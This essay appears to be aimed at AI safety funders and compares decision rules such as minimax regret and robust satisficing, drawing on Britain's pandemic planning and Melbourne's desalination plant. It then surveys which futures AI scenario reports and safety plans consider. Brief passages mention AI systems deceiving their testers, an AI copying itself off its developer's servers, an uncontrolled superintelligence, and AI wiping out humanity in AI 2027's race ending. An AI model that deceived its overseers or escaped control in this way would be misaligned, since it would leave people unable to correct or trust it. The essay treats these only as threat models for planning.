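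A planner who assumes that a disease cannot be slowed has no reason to build a testing system. Suppose £1 billion of extra hospital capacity would save 30,000 lives whether or not the disease could be slowed. The same money spent on testing and tracing would save 80,000 lives if the disease could be slowed and none if it could not. This planner will always choose the hospitals, while one who considers both possibilities and wants to save the most lives on average should choose testing if there is more than a 37.5% chance that the disease can be slowed. Choosing the hospitals may also make the first planner's assumption seem correct, because a country without testing will struggle to slow any disease.

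Covid-19 was serious, but governments could do more to limit its spread than the plan assumed. An AI safety funder could make a similar mistake by assuming that governments will ignore every warning about AI, and so refusing to fund work that would help them respond.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a significantly bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he had an interest in blaming what he inherited. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He believed the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was still sensible to have a plan in case all else failed.

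The strategy also told officials to prepare for milder pandemics, but Hallett found its guidance on these too vague to be useful. Britain had recently been through a milder pandemic, swine flu, which officially killed 457 people there in 2009 and 2010. Much of the stockpiled vaccine and protective equipment was not needed. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response in 2010, warned that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction, as some climate researchers did with RCP8.5.

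Planning around the worst case may also have delayed the response to Covid-19. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* recounts the evidence of Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service. He said the government was slow to act because it focused on how likely the worst case was and gave too little thought to what was likely to happen.

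### How much of this was the scenario's fault?

Britain was also underprepared for the bad case it had chosen. The influenza stockpile held little more than half of what officials thought they needed. An exercise in 2016 found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic, and by June 2020 the government had not finished work on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons. It had moved many of the staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Planning for a wider range of scenarios would not have solved those problems, and might have added to them. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, said it did not have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

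Two infectious disease experts told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. Hallett agreed, but concluded that investing in a testing and tracing system beforehand would plainly have been worthwhile. She was probably right, although that conclusion is much easier to reach after a pandemic. If fifty years had passed without one, the same system might have looked like a waste of money. Ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy almost as soon as Covid-19 arrived, so nobody knows how well an adapted version would have worked.

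### What the government changed

Hallett recommended that governments in the UK stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range, and consider how to prevent emergencies as well as deal with their consequences. For pandemics, she wanted planners to prepare responses to diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01% to more than 10% of those infected. This range would add both milder scenarios and some much worse than Covid-19.

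In its reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one worst case "in isolation". It promised to give alternative scenarios more prominence, but kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities. That benchmark makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds or masks a country might need, but it is less useful for deciding whether to invest in prevention, unless officials also estimate how much prevention would reduce the harm. The government also rejected a single emergency strategy for the whole UK as unwieldy.

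The UK replaced its 2011 pandemic strategy in March 2026. In its plan for England, the UK Government (2026) promises response plans for five routes of transmission, contact tracing that can expand, and tests that can reach the whole population if necessary. It has set aside around £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period. The commitments run to 2030, so it is too early to know whether the government will act on them better than its predecessors acted on the lessons of 2016.

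### Melbourne's desalination plant

Melbourne had a different problem. Its government built what a bad future would require, and then the rain came back.

During the Millennium Drought of the 2000s, Melbourne's largest reservoir fell to 16.5% of its capacity, according to the public utility Melbourne Water. The state of Victoria ordered a desalination plant that could produce 150 billion litres a year, about a third of the city's demand. In 2009 it signed a contract with a private company, AquaSure, which finished the plant in December 2012, after the drought had ended.

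The plant cost 3.5 billion Australian dollars to build. The Victorian Government's *Costs and payments* gives the maximum cost of the whole 30-year contract as $5.7 billion, including running the plant at full capacity throughout. The Nationals Victoria (2024), an opposition party, put it at $20 billion or more. The two figures are compatible because the government's gives future payments less weight than immediate ones, while the party's adds them up at face value. If the party's figure is right, the state will pay an average of about $720 million for each year of operation.

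Leaving the plant idle saves only a small part of this annual bill. The Victorian Government makes "water security payments" for construction and maintenance whether or not the plant produces any water, plus usage payments when it orders water. According to The Nationals Victoria, an order of 125 billion litres in 2021–22 cost $76.7 million, or about 61 cents per thousand litres.

The plant stood idle for about four years after it was finished, according to Government Career's *Desal running after idle years*. The first order was for 50 billion litres. Orders rose to 125 billion a year from 2019–20 to 2021–22, then fell to 15 billion, and in April 2024 the state decided it needed none. In April 2026 it ordered the full 150 billion litres, which Pump Industry (2026) reports as the largest order so far. By then the plant had supplied 505 billion litres, about a quarter of what it could have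 produced since it was finished.

### Mistake or insurance?

The Nationals Victoria accuse the state of wasting more than $200 million on desalinated water it did not need, including an order placed when the reservoirs were about 90% full. They want the state to wait until storage falls below 60% before ordering. The Victorian Government's *Desalination water order* (2026) says that storage can fall by up to 20% in one year of drought, which is more than the desalination plant can replace, so the state has to order early. This dispute is about when to run the plant, and involves far less money than the decision to build it.

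Building the plant may have been a sound decision even though the rain returned. Suppose there had been a 10% chance that the drought would continue and cost the city $60 billion, and that the plant would have prevented this loss. The plant would then have been worth $6 billion on average, slightly more than its maximum cost of $5.7 billion. With a 5% chance, it would have been worth only $3 billion. Whether the decision was sound depends on what the state could reasonably have believed in 2009, and it is unclear how seriously the state considered an early end to the drought.

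For the same reason, the large order in 2026 doesn't prove the decision right. Melbourne's storage had fallen from 78.6% to 67.1% in a year, only partly because of a lack of rain. The Victorian Government's *Desalinated water to boost storages* notes that the city had grown by 140,000 people in a year and used more water than its reservoirs collect in an average year. Population growth is gradual, so the state could have added some of the capacity later.

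### Would a smaller plant have been cheaper?

There is no known official costing of a smaller or staged plant, but a rough calculation can suggest how much money was at stake. The assumptions are that a half-size plant would have cost 65% as much as the full one, or about $2.3 billion, because it would still have needed a pipeline and a power supply; that adding the other half later would have cost $1.75 billion; and that money spent a year later counts for 5% less. These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out maintenance and the cost of any water shortages.

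| When the second half is needed | Cost of building in two stages | Compared with $3.5 billion for the full plant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $4.0 billion | $0.5 billion more |
| After 7 years (2019–20) | $3.5 billion | About the same |
| After 14 years (2026–27) | $3.2 billion | $0.3 billion less |
| Never | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion less |

Annual orders first exceeded half the plant's capacity in 2019–20. Building the plant in two stages would have saved almost nothing on construction if those orders were necessary, or about $0.3 billion if the critics are right that the city could have managed without them.

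If the drought had continued, the smaller plant would also have left Melbourne up to 75 billion litres a year short until the second half was ready. AquaSure took about three years to build the original plant. With the largest reservoir only 16.5% full, the state could reasonably have considered that risk more important than the chance of saving $1.2 billion.

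## Is regret a sound guide to choice?

How much Victoria should regret its desalination plant depends on which alternatives the plant is compared with. If the city never needed more than half the plant's capacity, the full plant cost about $1.2 billion more than a half-size one, based on rough figures for building in stages. But if nobody had thought of a half-size plant, no calculation of regret would have included that $1.2 billion. Critics see this dependence on the list of options as a serious flaw in using regret to make decisions.

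### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose the foundation choosing among Fortify, Harvest and Mixed receives a fourth proposal, Gamble, which would spend the whole budget preparing for safe and well-governed AI. Gamble is worth 125 in the benign future, 20 in the most likely one and 0 in the worst.

| | Regret in benign future | Regret in most likely future | Regret in worst future | Largest, with Gamble listed | Largest, without Gamble |
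|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortify | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Harvest | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Mixed | 45 | 2 | 7 | 45 | 15 |
| Gamble | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | – |

Adding Gamble changes the minimax regret choice from Mixed to Harvest, even though Gamble itself is not chosen and neither of the other two strategies has changed. Gamble only raises the best value attainable in the benign future from 95 to 125, which adds 30 to the regret of every other strategy in that future.

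The University of Washington's *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance* illustrates the problem with a diner who chooses chocolate cake over lemon cake and ice cream, then switches to lemon cake on learning that the ice cream has run out. This breaks Chernoff's condition, which says that an option chosen from a long list must also be chosen from any shorter list that still includes it. The foundation would also break the condition by switching back to Mixed if the applicant withdrew Gamble.

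An applicant who wanted money for Harvest could exploit this by submitting Gamble as a decoy. A supporter of Fortify could do the same with Shelter, a proposal worth 80 in the worst future and nothing in the other two. If Shelter were added to the original three strategies, it would come last, with a largest regret of 95, but minimax regret would now select Fortify. An extreme proposal can therefore make the rule favour strategies suited to good futures or to bad ones.

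One defence is that a new proposal can carry information. If Gamble could deliver 125, the foundation has learned that it would be giving up more in a benign future than it thought. This is a good reason to count Gamble only if the foundation might actually fund it. If the trustees would never risk the whole budget, they aren't giving up anything they would have taken. They could discard proposals that fall below some minimum in the worst future before calculating regret, though a proposal that only just met the minimum could still act as a decoy.

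Regret also has an advantage over maximin, because it meets Maskin's condition that adding the same amount to every option's value in one state should not change the choice. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) note that the Hurwicz rule fails this condition too. For example, if a new treaty made each of the original three strategies worth 30 more in the worst future, the Hurwicz rule with α at 0.5 would switch from Mixed to Harvest, although the treaty helps all three equally.

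Nor can a planner escape arbitrary choices by changing to a rule that ignores extra options. Gustafsson proves this with a few small tables, the largest of which amounts to this one:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose states 2 and 3 were originally a single state and C was not yet an option. A was then worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in the combined state, and B was worth 1 in state 1 and 2 in the combined state, so a planner with no idea of the odds should have been indifferent between them. If splitting a state makes no difference, the planner should still be indifferent. B and C differ only in whether the low value falls in state 1 or state 3, so the planner should be indifferent between those as well. If adding C doesn't affect the comparison of A with B, all three must be equally good, even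 though C is at least as good as A in every state and better in state 2.

No rule can satisfy all of these assumptions. Equal weights violates the one about splitting states. Minimax regret satisfies that one, but adding an option can change how it compares two others. It also rates A and C as equally good here, since each has a largest regret of 1. Planners can fix this tie by discarding dominated options, but the dependence on other options is part of how regret works. A funder choosing between these two rules is therefore choosing whether to depend on how people have divided up the futures or on which proposals they have submitted.

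### Doing well enough

The developers of RDM usually recommend robust satisficing, which is less strict than minimax regret. The planner chooses the strategy that does well enough across the widest range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, reconstruct the case for this rule from the work of Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND. They argue that the case has to rest on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable rather than on a track record, because the method is too new for anyone to have observed its long-run results.

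A strategy can be best according to the planner's best-guess probabilities and disastrous according to others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Philosophers sometimes picture the planner as a committee in which each member holds one set of probabilities that fits the evidence. Maximising expected value on a best guess means using only one member's probabilities. Some rules allow any option that at least one member considers best, which also gives single members too much power. Others rank each option by the lowest expected value any member assigns it, and so use only the view of the member most pessimistic about it.

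Robust satisficing instead counts how many members find each strategy acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. They contrast it with Martin Starr's 1966 rule, which gives each member one vote for the best option, as in most elections. Suppose 40% of the committee prefers a carbon tax and 60% prefers a tax combined with subsidies. Under Starr's rule, the combined policy wins. But if someone then offers two versions of it, with larger and smaller subsidies, the 60% may split evenly, and the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this, since most members who accept one version will accept the other.

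Suppose the foundation members' probabilities for the benign future are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each member divides the rest equally between the other two futures. The table shows the share of members who would approve each strategy under two standards.

| Expected value required | Fortify | Mixed | Harvest | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 100% | 87% | 75% | 65% |
| At least 55 | 0% | 72% | 67% | 61% |

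Gamble has no effect on the other strategies' votes. But Fortify goes from unanimous approval to almost none when the standard rises by 5 points, because its value hardly depends on which future occurs. So the foundation would have to defend its choice of standard as carefully as other planners defend their probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad insist that the standard should be a fixed amount. RDM analysts more often set it in terms of regret, which brings back the decoy problem. If the foundation accepts any regret up to 15, Mixed passes in all three futures. Once Gamble is added to the list, Mixed passes in only two, the same number as Fortify. Lempert and his colleagues defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is much more important that adding a losing option doesn't change the winner.

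They also argue that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better than regret does. If people discovered that an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect was about to make the Earth uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret, even though the outcome would be a catastrophe. This is a good objection to using regret to measure how bad a future is. It matters less for choosing between strategies, since no choice would help in that future.

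### Two challenges to robust satisficing

The first challenge is that the method may rely on probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that most of the committee approves a strategy, the planner has to decide how much each member counts. If the foundation treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely to be correct, it could use their average, 50%, as its own probability. Gamble would then have the highest expected value, 67.5, and Fortify the lowest, 52.5, even though Fortify wins unanimously under the lower standard.

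Mogensen and Thorstad reply that perhaps no member of the committee is correct, though they are unsure how persuasive this is. When the evidence is vague, the right response may be an equally vague opinion, which the whole committee represents. Counting members would then not be the same as estimating which of them is right. But writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists.

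The reply also fails for the more common version of the method, which counts futures, because exactly one future will come about. Counting the futures in which a strategy passes is the same as giving each future equal probability and scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. An RDM analyst can avoid this by using the count only to find where a strategy fails. If the analyst uses the count to choose a strategy, the objection seems to me decisive in practice, if not in principle.

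The second challenge is to explain why planners should look for strategies that are good enough across many futures rather than ones that are best in the most futures. The comparison with voting supplies an answer, since counting only first places splits the vote. But approval voting may not be the best alternative, as Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge. Some other voting methods need no standard of acceptability, which the two see as the biggest obstacle to their argument.

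### Ambiguity aversion and equal odds

A similar dispute has run for years on forums where people discuss AI safety and charitable giving. weeatquince (2020), in *How to think about an uncertain future*, argued that people trying to improve the long-term future rely too heavily on expected-value calculations and should borrow methods from RAND and risk managers. One commenter doubted that funders relied on such calculations. Another, Nuño Sempere, suspected that some experts had given up forecasting because forecasts exposed them to criticism, and had justified this afterwards. Two months later he was less sure of this, because he had found that an expected-value estimate for one charity was mostly noise.

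*Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post based on a 2022 talk, recommends using simulation models to find policies that hold up in "particularly vulnerable scenarios". A critic replied that minimising regret shows the greatest possible aversion to ambiguity, which is a preference for options whose results depend little on unknown odds. The critic said this approach could lead planners to give up enormous benefits or ignore bad outcomes that are far more likely.

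The charge that minimax regret ignores likely outcomes is fair. Suppose one strategy has a regret of 29 in nine of ten futures and none in the tenth, while another has a regret of 30 in the tenth and none in the other nine. Minimax regret selects the first because its maximum regret is lower. The charge of giving up enormous benefits fits maximin better, because minimax regret counts a missed benefit as a regret. A commenter on the 2024 LessWrong question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities decision* complained that maximin leaves people choosing the least catastrophic of several options that all look catastrophic.

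The defender of the 2022 post agreed that planning for wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but said that planners can use existing methods and their own judgement to select relevant scenarios. That is reasonable, but judging which futures are too unlikely to include requires at least a rough idea of their probability.

Another critic asked why a planner who knows nothing about the probabilities of *n* outcomes shouldn't assign each one 1/*n*. If a project might be worth 1,000, 500 or −500, and doing nothing is worth 0, the project's average is about 333, so the planner should go ahead. Defenders answered that equal probabilities are appropriate only when the evidence is evenly balanced. On questions such as a policy's long-run effect, there is often a lot of evidence on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. Two careful researchers could then produce precise estimates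 with opposite signs, and it would be unwise to stake a large budget on either.

Another commenter on the LessWrong question preferred a compromise, which is to state one probability and say how easily it might change. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, gives a stronger argument for single probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets in turn. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, while the second does the opposite. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability for the claim will want at least one of them, since the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But someone who will say only that the probability is between 30% and 70% may refuse both, because neither is favourable across that whole range.

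A foundation could make the same mistake with two grants, one that helps if alignment is easy and another that helps if it is hard. Each grant looks like a bet on unknown odds when judged alone, but the two together might do well either way. The foundation could see this by comparing whole portfolios of grants, without agreeing on how likely alignment is to be hard.

### Does a crude model call for a cruder rule?

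Some defenders accept that a planner with unlimited time should maximise expected value, but point out that real planners have only simple models full of errors. Choosing the best option in such a model may mean choosing one that looks good because of an error. Statisticians call a similar problem overfitting, where a formula matches the quirks of its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly.

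For example, suppose a funder knows that one grant is worth 55. Ten speculative grants are really worth 50 each, but the funder's estimates are off by up to 20 points in either direction. If every error in that range is equally likely, there is a 99% chance that at least one speculative grant will appear to be worth more than 55. A funder who always picks the highest estimate will therefore nearly always choose a worse grant. Mogensen and Thorstad likewise note that simple rules which ignore some information can outperform more complex ones.

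This argument supports robust satisficing better than it supports minimax regret, which depends on the highest estimate in every future. Gamble changes the foundation's choice only if it is worth more than 105 in the benign future. If its true value there were 100 and the applicant had exaggerated, the foundation would fund Harvest when it would have chosen Mixed with accurate figures. An expected-value planner could also reduce the problem by lowering speculative estimates before comparing them. Nobody appears to have tested which approach works best for AI safety grants.

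### What each rule requires of a benign world

An expected-value planner has to give the benign future a probability, which colleagues can then dispute. With the remaining probability again shared equally, adding Gamble doesn't change the thresholds for Mixed (about 15%) and Harvest (about 41%), but Gamble takes over at about 45%. A planner would need unusually precise beliefs to favour Harvest, since it is best only between about 41% and 45%, yet minimax regret selects it.

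Planners who use equal odds avoid arguing about probabilities, but they have to decide what counts as one future. If the foundation split its benign future into one where alignment is easy and one where institutions are competent, with the same values in both, the total probability of a benign future would rise from a third to a half. Of the original three strategies, the foundation would then choose Harvest instead of Mixed. Maximin avoids both problems by ignoring the benign future.

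A planner who minimises regret gives the benign future only as much weight as the best proposal for using it warrants. This could be a serious weakness in AI safety if most applicants specialise in preventing catastrophe.

Robust satisficing can take account of good futures if the planner sets a separate standard for each future. Suppose the foundation required a value of at least 30 in the worst future, 50 in the most likely one and 75 in the benign one. Only Mixed would meet all three standards, whether or not Gamble or Shelter was also an option. But to know whether 75 is a reasonable standard for the benign future, the foundation would still need to work out what a good strategy could achieve there.

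## Which futures do AI safety plans consider?

People planning for AI safety consider more than the most likely and the worst cases. Several published sets of AI scenarios describe a benign world, and a foundation can start from these to work out what it could achieve in one. But planners tend to choose futures to identify dangers, and they rarely work out what a cautious strategy would give up in good futures.

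### Scenario reports

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, hosted the workshop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how the organisers chose the futures to discuss. They combined five speeds of AI progress up to 2030, two levels of human control over AI and three patterns of competition between developers, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 futures. They then selected five:

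- AI Stall: AI in 2030 is only slightly more capable than in 2026, but more reliable and much more widely used.
- Precarious Precipice: AI keeps improving but does not yet match people at everything.
- Hypercompetition: two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
- Hyperpower: a single company or country controls one.
- Rogue ASI: nobody controls the superintelligence.

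The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because they considered them more challenging and more neglected. Superintelligence features in 6 of the 30 futures but in 3 of the 5 they selected. They thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. The discussion of security in both scenarios focuses on war and tyranny.

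AI Stall is benign in that progress is slow and control improves. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call its assumption of so little progress "highly unrealistic" and use the scenario to mark the lower end of the range. They still propose policies specific to it, such as spreading AI through the economy, widening access to computing power and retraining workers who lose their jobs. Their general recommendations also include removing regulatory obstacles to the use of AI. A planner who considered only the likely and worst cases could easily have missed these ideas. Their main recommendation, though, is still to prepare for very powerful AI within five years.

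The workshop paid less attention to the possibility of institutions doing better than expected. Its organisers listed public officials' ability to understand AI among the variables they mostly left out. In a footnote, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a world in which governments agree to stop AI development short of human level. They think this world would be hard to maintain but could be very prosperous, and safer than one in which AI progress plateaued by itself. This benign world with competent institutions did not become one of the five scenarios.

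*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The Plateau begins with developers running short of good training data and investors losing interest. The scenario branches in mid-2027, when a leading company makes one last attempt to build a much better system.

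In A Bright Winter, the attempt disappoints. AI shares crash, but people have time to adapt, cheap AI tools spread, and nobody uses AI to create a new biological weapon. In Decentralised Mayhem, the attempt succeeds. A rival then releases a similar system as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of cyberattacks. Both endings follow the same slow start, so a planner could not tell from the early years alone whether the outcome would be benign.

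The Centre for Future Generations also published its reasons for leaving futures out. It began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research, which gave 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers. It then discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The Centre says it excluded the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

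This is the clearest documented case of planners leaving out a future because it was good. The omission matters for anyone deciding whether to ban such models, because a ban has its highest regret in the future the team removed, where people use the models widely without disaster. A Bright Winter fills part of the gap, since open models keep prices low there, but these are mostly older or smaller.

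RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to perform any intellectual task that people can. The futures combine two ways of developing AGI, by one actor or by several, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. Two of the eight are good from an American point of view. In one, a coalition of democracies leads, and in the other, the United States regains the kind of dominance it had in the 1990s.

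Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for their impact rather than their probability, partly because even a small chance of catastrophe may call for a response. They also assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. Their list therefore includes no future in which AI turns out to be less powerful than expected, and AI progress is slow only if somebody stops development.

*AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a single story of very fast progress with two endings. Researchers at the leading American company find signs that their best system is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going to stay ahead of China, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to systems that people can monitor more easily and solves alignment, though a small group ends up with enormous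 power.

The slowdown ending is only partly a benign world, because AI arrives just as early as in the other ending and the improvement comes largely from the company's decision. That decision is part of the company's own strategy, but for a foundation with no influence over the company it is a fact about the future. The foundation could reasonably ask which of its grants would be useful if the company chose well. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered the scenario as a forecast and did not use it to compare grants or policies.

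### Research agendas

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its plan for preventing AGI from causing severe harm. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI will arrive, but find it plausible that developers will build it by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach consisting mainly of safety measures that developers could quickly add to their current training methods.

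This plan prepares for an early date, which need not be the most likely date or the worst outcome. It makes two fairly optimistic choices that someone planning for the worst case would not make. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not suddenly become far more capable without a comparable increase in computing power or research effort, so developers will be able to test their methods as they go. They also leave new dangers from superintelligence to later work.

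They also take the downsides of caution seriously. For most risks, they prefer to release a technology in stages and fix problems as they appear, because rules that come too early can do more harm than good. They cite the deregulation of airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. They reserve precaution for harms so severe that waiting for evidence would be too dangerous, and they accept that some of the resulting research may prove unnecessary.

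The plan is most likely to neglect a world in which powerful AI arrives late. If it came in 2045, researchers would have time for projects that could not finish by 2030. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and say such projects are worth funding. Their examples include formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification, and agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act. But they focus their plan on methods that would be ready sooner. That is sensible for a company if somebody else pays for the slower work, but a foundation that copied DeepMind's priorities would neglect that work too.

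Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a wider range of assumptions about alignment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the company's view that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe "could lie anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". Anthropic's 2023 statement of this view describes a portfolio of research meant to be useful across that range. It also covers dangers that would remain if alignment were easy, including deliberate misuse and shifts in power between countries.

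Hastings-Woodhouse applies the range to a hypothetical AGI project run by the US government. She recommends that the project keep measuring how hard alignment is. Alignment would look hard if AI systems kept deceiving their testers despite attempts to stop them, and easier if the remedies kept working as systems grew. The project would pause or stop if the evidence were bad enough.

None of her seven proposed safety features specifies what the project should change if the evidence is good, such as whether to move money from alignment research to preventing misuse. She does advise its leaders to plan from the beginning for what they would do with AGI if they succeeded, but she gives them a much clearer procedure for discovering that alignment is too hard than for discovering that it is easy.

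### Company safety policies

The developers of the most advanced AI also publish safety policies that commit them to test their systems for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a system crosses a set threshold. For example, a company might restrict access to a system that could help a novice make a biological weapon. These policies don't depend on a forecast, because if AI progress stalled, systems would not reach the higher thresholds and the company would never have to pay for the strictest safeguards.

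Mengesha (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint to the one about benign worlds. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues that frontier AI safety policies "implicitly assume that preventative measures will succeed" and neglect what companies and governments should do together if those measures fail. Britain's influenza plan had the reverse fault of assuming that containment would fail.

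One of Mengesha's examples is an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's computers but cannot improve itself. Existing policies set out how to prevent serious incidents but include no agreed response to one like this. The developer, cloud providers and several governments might have to act within hours, without knowing one another's plans.

Even very good prevention leaves some need for response plans. If a safeguard stopped 99% of attempts to get around it, and each attempt were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Mengesha still regards prevention as the best investment against existential risk, but thinks extra money might now do more good if spent on preparing a response. Companies have little incentive to fund this preparation themselves, because they would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit.

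As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies record in advance what they would do in a range of scenarios. Mengesha also recommends using Robust Decision Making to test safety policies.

The futures missing here are mostly accidents people could recover from, which are neither benign worlds nor the worst case. Mengesha's criticism is therefore compatible with the worry about benign worlds. A company that plans only for successful prevention may be unprepared for a failure and also have no procedure for dropping safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

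### How fast does the most likely case move?

Planners who want to include the most likely case need an expected date for powerful AI, and estimates of that date have changed a lot in a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median researcher gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey one year earlier had put the date at 2060. The newer results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered in 2023, so the figure was about three years old when RAND cited it.

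The expected date on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, or about six years earlier with each year.

By late 2026, two founders of DeepMind were giving much earlier dates for AGI. Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026). Shane Legg, who co-wrote DeepMind's safety plan, gave "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). The table shows how a planner relying on each forecast would regard a future in which AGI arrives in 2040.

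| Forecast | Expected date | AGI in 2040 would be |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 | 20 years early |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 7 years early |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | About 2033 | 7 years late |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | By 2029 | At least 11 years late |
| Legg, November 2026 | Before 2028 | At least 12 years late |

A planner who used the 2023 survey would count this future among the bad ones, while one who agreed with Legg would call it benign. The rows do not form a single trend, because the forecasters had different kinds of AI in mind. Metaculus uses an easier standard than the surveys, and Legg's "Minimal AGI" is presumably an easier standard than Hassabis's, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. When the 2023 survey asked about automating all human labour instead of all tasks, the median answer was 2116. The views of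 two company founders are also weak evidence of what most experts believe. But the two surveys asked similar questions, and their answers differ by 13 years.

Forecasts sometimes move later as well. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's own estimate moved from about 2027 to about 2030. But they also cite an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

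Good scenarios can go out of date for the same reason. In The Plateau, AI progress has slowed markedly by late 2026, but AI has in fact continued to improve quickly. Progress could still stall in 2027 or later, but much more capable systems would already be in use by then, and they could do more good and more harm than the ones in the scenario. Planners who want to include a slowdown scenario will have to keep updating it.

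Sarma and colleagues do not develop a scenario in which progress stagnates. They warn against planning around "comfortable" futures, and argue from experience that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools useful in easier ones. This is probably true of some investments, such as training officials to evaluate AI systems, but unlikely to be true of all. In the California reservoir study, for example, rules trained on some kinds of dry futures did badly in wet ones.

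They consider what happens if AGI arrives late. They list investments that would be worthwhile whether it came in 2030 or 2050, and describe the harms of preparing too heavily for an early date. For example, strict rules could favour large companies over small ones and discourage research whose absence nobody would notice.

### How far does the premise hold?

| Plan | Futures considered | Is any benign? | Do the recommendations use it? |
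|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Five, from a stall to uncontrolled superintelligence | Yes, AI Stall | Yes, with its own policy responses |
| Özcan and colleagues | Five, from a plateau to rapid take-off | Yes, A Bright Winter | The think tank tests policy options against its scenarios |
| Pavel and colleagues | Eight outcomes of AGI | Yes, two that favour the United States | The stated aim is to broaden policymakers' thinking |
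| *AI 2027* | Fast progress with two endings | Partly, the slowdown ending | No, it is a forecast |
| Sarma and colleagues | AGI in the near term, by 2050, or by a different technical route | Yes, late arrival | Yes, in choosing investments that suit any date |
| Shah and colleagues | Powerful AI possibly by 2030, with later dates left open | Yes, late arrival | Only in a brief endorsement of slower research |
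| Anthropic's 2023 statement | Alignment anywhere from very easy to impossible | Yes, easy alignment | Yes, through a research portfolio |

Scenario reports usually include at least one good future, so the premise is mostly wrong about them. The Canadian workshop even drew recommendations from its own. The bias appears in how the other futures are chosen. The Canadian organisers favoured extreme cases, Pavel and colleagues favoured high-impact ones, and the Centre for Future Generations dropped a good future that it did not consider unlikely. They may have had good reasons to concentrate on danger, but a reader who treated their lists as balanced would overestimate how many plausible futures are bad.

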